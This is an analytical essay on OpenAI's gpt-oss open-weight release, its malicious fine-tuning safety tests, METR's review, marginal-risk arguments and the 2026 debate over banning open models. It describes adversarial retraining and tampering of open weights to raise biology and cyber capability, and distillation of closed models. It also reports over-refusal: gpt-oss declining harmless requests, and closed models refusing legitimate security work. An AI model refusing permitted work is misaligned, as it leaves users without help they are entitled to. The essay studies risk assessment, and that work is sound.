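The second reply is reasonable, but ProtocolQA was also the one test on which o3 had not beaten the experts. Dropping it would have made a High rating harder to avoid, at least until OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also fell short.

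METR had made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR considered five of its six urgent requests fulfilled. In the sixth, it had asked for clear criteria for rating a model High, such as which expert scores the model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that also takes threat models and safeguards into account. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them.

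The announcement correctly said that independent experts had reviewed the methodology, but METR's review did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI had also limited the review to advice that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR said that this had not altered its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft study and the published one.

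### What the test can show about later attackers

Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it this way before release. OpenAI probably had better training methods than almost anyone likely to misuse the model. If its specialists could not make gpt-oss highly dangerous with millions of dollars' worth of computing, a small group of amateurs was unlikely to do so in 2025.

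Despite the study's title, the test cannot establish a worst case, because someone else may make the model more capable than OpenAI did. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that the model's cybersecurity scores are probably lower bounds. Wallace and colleagues wrote that they might have fallen short because their training data was small and patchy, their tools were simple, and they had not tried restoring the biology content that OpenAI had filtered out. Casper and colleagues add that people can alter a model by merging it with others or editing it directly, and that researchers don't yet know which kinds of tampering a test must include.

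OpenAI's best evidence against this worry is that it looked for easy gains and found few. In cybersecurity, it tried several further methods, and none added more than four percentage points. In biology, having the model answer repeatedly and taking the most common answer did not help. These results suggest that gpt-oss was close to the limit of what mid-2025 methods could get out of it, but they are little evidence of what later methods could do.

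The assumptions behind OpenAI's test did not cover attackers who use a version of gpt-oss that someone else has retrained. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. Someone without the resources to do that retraining could then download the result.

OpenAI could not undo the release if any of this happened. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems in gpt-oss, but it launched the contest with the release, so the findings could improve only later models and other people's safeguards.

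The danger from gpt-oss itself may still shrink with time. An attacker with much better tools in a few years will probably also have much better open models to use them on, and little reason to use gpt-oss. This is a fair point in OpenAI's favour, but it assumes that other developers will keep releasing stronger models.

### A baseline that rises with every release

The marginal-risk argument, which OpenAI had already used when it released the full GPT-2, also depends on what other developers release. Wallace and colleagues wrote that they emphasized marginal risk more than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do so little after publishing the weights. But the fact that nobody can reverse the release could equally be a reason to pay more attention to absolute risk.

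This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer uses it. Suppose a new model can score three points above the best open model without counting as a significant advance. After ten such releases, open models score 30 points higher, although no developer has taken a significant step. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A developer can compare its model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available, and company policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. Only the second baseline rises as companies release more models. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* likewise warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which many small increases in risk add up. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects on moral grounds, arguing that "everyone else is doing it" is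 a poor excuse for endangering people's lives and that developers should be coordinating to avoid unacceptable risks.

The baseline had risen a long way by August 2025. In March 2024 OpenAI had told the US government that none of its models came close to High. In July 2025 it began treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, and METR described o3 as close to the threshold. By OpenAI's own measure, its models were more dangerous than when it had kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 closed. It could still argue that the marginal risk was small because its competitors had released similar models.

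Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warned that a series of releases could push open models to High or beyond "even without any clear step change improvements", and said developers should therefore also consider absolute risk. They expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that releasing them safely would then require new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

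To guard against this upward creep, OpenAI required a model to pass both tests. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought this was the right rule if failing either test would really have stopped the release. OpenAI was not supposed to release a model that an attacker could raise to High, even if others had already published many similar ones. This limits the creep, provided that High keeps the same meaning from one release to the next. OpenAI has not published its thresholds, so outsiders cannot check whether the meaning stays the same or how close gpt-oss came to High.

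## How safety commentators judged the shift, 2025 to 2026

### Mowshowitz on the remark

Safety commentators have written far more about OpenAI's open models than about Altman's "wrong side of history" remark. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, responded to the remark within days of the Reddit session. In *o3-mini Early Days and the OpenAI AMA*, he called Altman's answer "catastrophically bad". He thinks that building AGI and open-sourcing it would be a recipe for human extinction.

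Zvi Mowshowitz dislikes the phrase "wrong side of history" whoever uses it. He argued that it tells people to side with whoever will be powerful later, or else, and gives them no reason to think the cause is right. He also thought it foolish of Altman to say this about a policy that OpenAI was still following and would have to keep following. In his view, opening OpenAI's leading models would be "existentially risky", ruin its business and harm national security, and the US government would probably stop it anyway. He thought Altman had conceded the argument to advocates of open models without being able to give them what they wanted, and he expected them to quote the line endlessly.

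Mowshowitz had no problem with Weil's milder answer and thought releasing more past models would be good for both OpenAI and the world. But he doubted that any realistic new strategy would go much beyond "a little of that, as a treat, when the coast is clear".

This was a good forecast of gpt-oss. It is less helpful for understanding OpenAI's motives, because Mowshowitz cited both the danger and the business model as reasons for the same policy, and either alone could have been enough.

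### Praise for the testing, doubts about the release

In August 2025 Mowshowitz reviewed gpt-oss without returning to the remark. He thought the models were clearly good at the kinds of reasoning OpenAI had built them for. Users reported that the models struggled elsewhere, knew very little about the world and refused too many requests. One user typed the lyrics of "Gangsta's Paradise" and couldn't get the model to confirm what they were. Mowshowitz thought the strictness made sense, since people have more ways to attack an open model's safeguards.

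Even some people who dislike open releases approved of the testing. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, credited the company for fine-tuning gpt-oss before judging it, getting useful outside feedback and publishing which recommendations it had adopted. But he said OpenAI had broken an earlier promise to test all its frontier models this rigorously, and had quietly withdrawn the promise after he pointed this out. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, opposes open-sourcing frontier models but wrote that OpenAI seemed to have acted "as responsibly as possible", which he called "a very low bar". He thought gpt-oss was unlikely to help a bioterrorist more than the unmonitored models already available.

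By Mowshowitz's account, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biological tests and thought the release made the world safer on balance. He thought so even though he saw about a 25% chance that people would later decide the model had been High all along, in which case the release would have broken OpenAI's own rule against releasing a High model.

These judgments don't imply that OpenAI was wrong to keep its earlier models closed. Adler and Manheim judged how OpenAI carried out the release. Greenblatt endorsed the release itself, but someone can think gpt-oss did more good than harm in 2025 and still think OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-4's weights in 2023.

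Mowshowitz was less easily satisfied. OpenAI had concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, but he thought one of its charts showed "a potentially substantial jump". He also noted that gpt-oss was much cheaper and faster to run than Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter Chinese model in the comparison.

Mowshowitz's main worry was distillation, which OpenAI had not mentioned as a danger in the model card. Anyone who runs gpt-oss can read its full reasoning, so a Chinese developer could train its own model on that. It could also build directly on the weights, or study them for clues to OpenAI's training methods. Mowshowitz expected Chinese companies to rush to do all of this and narrow the gap with American ones. He expected people to then cite the narrower gap as proof that American controls on chip exports had failed. He wrote that OpenAI had "made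 a huge mistake" even if one ignored the risk of misuse.

Mowshowitz also gave the best counterargument, that nobody would want to build on the models if they weren't good enough. So far, events have supported the counterargument more than his worry. The gap did narrow over the following year, and he thinks distillation was part of the reason. But in *On Kimi K3*, his review of the strongest Chinese model of July 2026, he said its makers had distilled Anthropic's Claude, which is closed. Copying happened much as he feared, but a stronger model behind an API seems to have been more useful to copy than an open one.

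Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had returned to open-weight models because it gave in to pressure. People on social media and in Washington had been insisting that America must lead in open models, and OpenAI "felt like the bad guys for the wrong reasons." This explanation doesn't depend on OpenAI having changed its view of the risk, but it overlaps with competition, since the pressure came partly from fear of losing to China. gpt-oss had too little general knowledge to replace ChatGPT for most people, and a Hugging Face user quoted in the review had a more cynical theory, that OpenAI had stripped that knowledge out to keep the two from competing. Other users guessed that OpenAI had trained the model mostly on machine-written text to avoid copyright trouble and harmful content.

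### What OpenAI released after gpt-oss

After gpt-oss, OpenAI published more weights, but for narrow purposes. If Altman meant that OpenAI had wronged the public by keeping its models closed, more releases like gpt-oss should have followed.

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that reason about whether a message breaks a safety policy written by a developer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as fine-tuned versions of the two gpt-oss models, under the same licence. Because the models read the policy each time they check a message, the developer can change it without retraining them.

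By April 2026 OpenAI had also put a research model called circuit-sparsity on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It is listed there beside gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, two safety reasoning models built on gpt-oss. Circuit-sparsity has only 0.4 billion parameters and is meant for studying how a network works inside. LLM Reference's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* (2026) describes another release, the OpenAI Privacy Filter, which finds personal information in text so that people can remove it on their own computers.

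These are useful things to give away, and two of them serve safety work directly. But there was still no sign of a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss in late 2026. OpenAI's *Research* page lists GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and several smaller models after that, but no new open-weight model between 9 July and 4 November. In late August, OpenAI still used gpt-oss-120b to show how fast its own new chip was (*Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*).

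OpenAI has released one general open model in well over a year, which looks more like Mowshowitz's occasional treat than a change of principle. However, OpenAI was already treating one of its own products as High in biology before gpt-oss came out, and a much stronger open model might fail the tests that gpt-oss passed. The company might therefore release nothing more either because it takes its own rule seriously or because it wants to protect its sales.

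### Kimi K3 and Dean Ball's post

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July. It said that K3 still trailed the best closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 beat both in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see), according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). In *Import AI 465* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that publishing such a model would spread "broadly uncontrollable powerful AI into the world". He expected this to bring a vast range of benefits, along with dangers that nobody could yet name.

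The Trump administration again began to consider banning Chinese open models. Officials had earlier discussed putting Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist, and letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that covertly distilled American models on an industrial scale. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) reported that Moonshot denied having distilled Fable.

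Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and was now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, joined the debate with a long post on X, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full. Ball thought K3 was a very good model and that distillation could not explain away its performance. His most quoted claim was that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that free models reduce what companies can charge for closed ones, so investors will put less money into building the next generation. He argued that if open models came to dominate, the state would end up paying for AI as a public service, which he called "full AI communism" and a "dystopian hellscape". He also predicted that the administration would find it easier to scare regulated businesses away from Chinese models with vague official warnings than to ban the models.

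Critics read Ball's prediction as a request for a ban. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, replied "What a stupid thing to say", and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to remove their open competitors. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* (2026) reported both responses. Mowshowitz thought the critics had misread Ball, who opposed a ban.

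Ball was less worried about the risks than his critics recognized. He wrote that open models as capable as K3 probably make the world slightly, but not noticeably, more dangerous, and that he might be fine with their release. In a later post, he said the most advanced models were approaching the point where open release would be too great a threat to national security, unless someone made a major technical breakthrough in safety, but added, "I don't think we're there yet." He expected governments to clamp down once they understood the danger, and to tolerate less risk than he would.

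Altman's remark had implied that history was moving towards open models. Ball did not mention the remark, but he thought history would soon move the other way for the strongest models, and that an honest analyst had to say so. He was not speaking for OpenAI. Boaz Barak, a colleague there, said the company doesn't tell its staff what to write and often has no agreed view. Altman had also said in 2025 that not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him.

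Ball's economic argument resembles the one Altman made in his 2022 email to the board, where he saw an open model as a way to make it harder for newcomers to raise money. By 2026 Chinese companies were giving away strong models, and OpenAI was among the companies that stood to lose investment.

Nathan Lambert, the researcher who had heard of OpenAI's earlier discussions about open models, accepted this economic argument but drew the opposite conclusion. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he agreed that open models reduce the leading laboratories' profits and so slow the arrival of the most powerful AI. He thought this was good for society, because it gives people more time to solve hard problems and leaves less power with a few companies, any of which might fail to control the technology safely. This safety argument for open weights holds even if the models can do harm, provided they stay somewhat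 behind the best closed ones. Lambert wanted a buffer of several months before open models caught up.

### OpenAI signs the July letter

On Friday 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, promoted it in his first post on X. The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta and Mistral, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the three absent companies would gain most from a crackdown.

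OpenAI signed the open letter almost immediately. Google followed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and Anthropic never signed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

OpenAI's position was little surprise. The day before the letter came out, its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", though he did not openly oppose a ban. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, was "honestly not buying" any of the companies' high-minded reasons. She suspected that OpenAI was worried about the government deciding which models a company may offer. In June the administration had effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw two closed models over security concerns, and OpenAI had worked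 closely with officials before it could launch GPT-5.6 Sol. On this view, OpenAI had a reason to resist restrictions on open models even if it never meant to release another.

Lawfare also repeated a claim by one of Axios' sources that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby the administration every few months for a ban on open weights. The source is anonymous and did not name OpenAI in the passage Lawfare cited, so this is weak evidence against the company. Signing went against OpenAI's narrow interest in one respect, since a ban would have removed cheaper rivals. But OpenAI gave up little by signing, and it went on selling closed models.

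### Do open models make AI safer?

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which OpenAI and others signed, goes well beyond opposing a ban. It says that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". It concedes that altered copies of an open model are hard to trace, but argues that closed models can also be stolen or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It also argues that open weights let many more people look for flaws and build safeguards, and that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability.

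Some of this is plainly right, since much research on how models work needs direct access to the weights. Two of the signatories, EleutherAI and Goodfire, do such research. The argument about defenders also has some support. Closed models sometimes refuse legitimate security work because the developer can't reliably tell it from an attack. Sacks passed on a report that K3 had done a defensive task that Fable and Sol refused, and Lambert warned that a ban would leave Americans using guarded models while foreign attackers used unguarded ones.

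Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, answered in a company post on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. He instead proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

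But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the reverse was at least as likely. Biology worried him most. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon from easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even if all goes well. Giving more people access to the same model would not close that gap.

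Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from a crackdown on distillation. Still, the biology argument is good, and the signatories drew their case mostly from software, where a defender can often fix a flaw soon after finding it. Amodei also conceded that testing might show some open models are safe, and pointed to research on training methods that could make them safer. OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss is closer to what Amodei asked for than to the signatories' optimism.

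How much this matters in practice depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Before K3 appeared, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on narrow cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months a year earlier. Mowshowitz, who reported the figures, noted that open models do relatively well on such tasks and that the best models were nearing the test's maximum score. On one long simulated attack, the best open model got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. After K3, Lambert put the gap in general ability at three to five months, while Mowshowitz's best guess was six.

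Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in the months before anyone can download a similar open model. The shorter the closed models' lead, the less time defenders have, which supports Amodei's case for testing open models before release. But a short lead also strengthens the marginal-risk argument for releases like gpt-oss, and it fits the more modest reading of Altman's remark, that OpenAI had misjudged where the industry was going.

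Neither Mowshowitz nor Lambert expected the lead to stay harmless. Mowshowitz gave about a 10% chance that people would regret K3's release and about a 2% chance that it was a rather serious mistake. He was much more worried about an open model as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model that can carry out complex cyberattacks largely on its own. Lambert thought even an open Mythos would do relatively little harm in 2026, but he did not think this would hold for the far stronger models to come.
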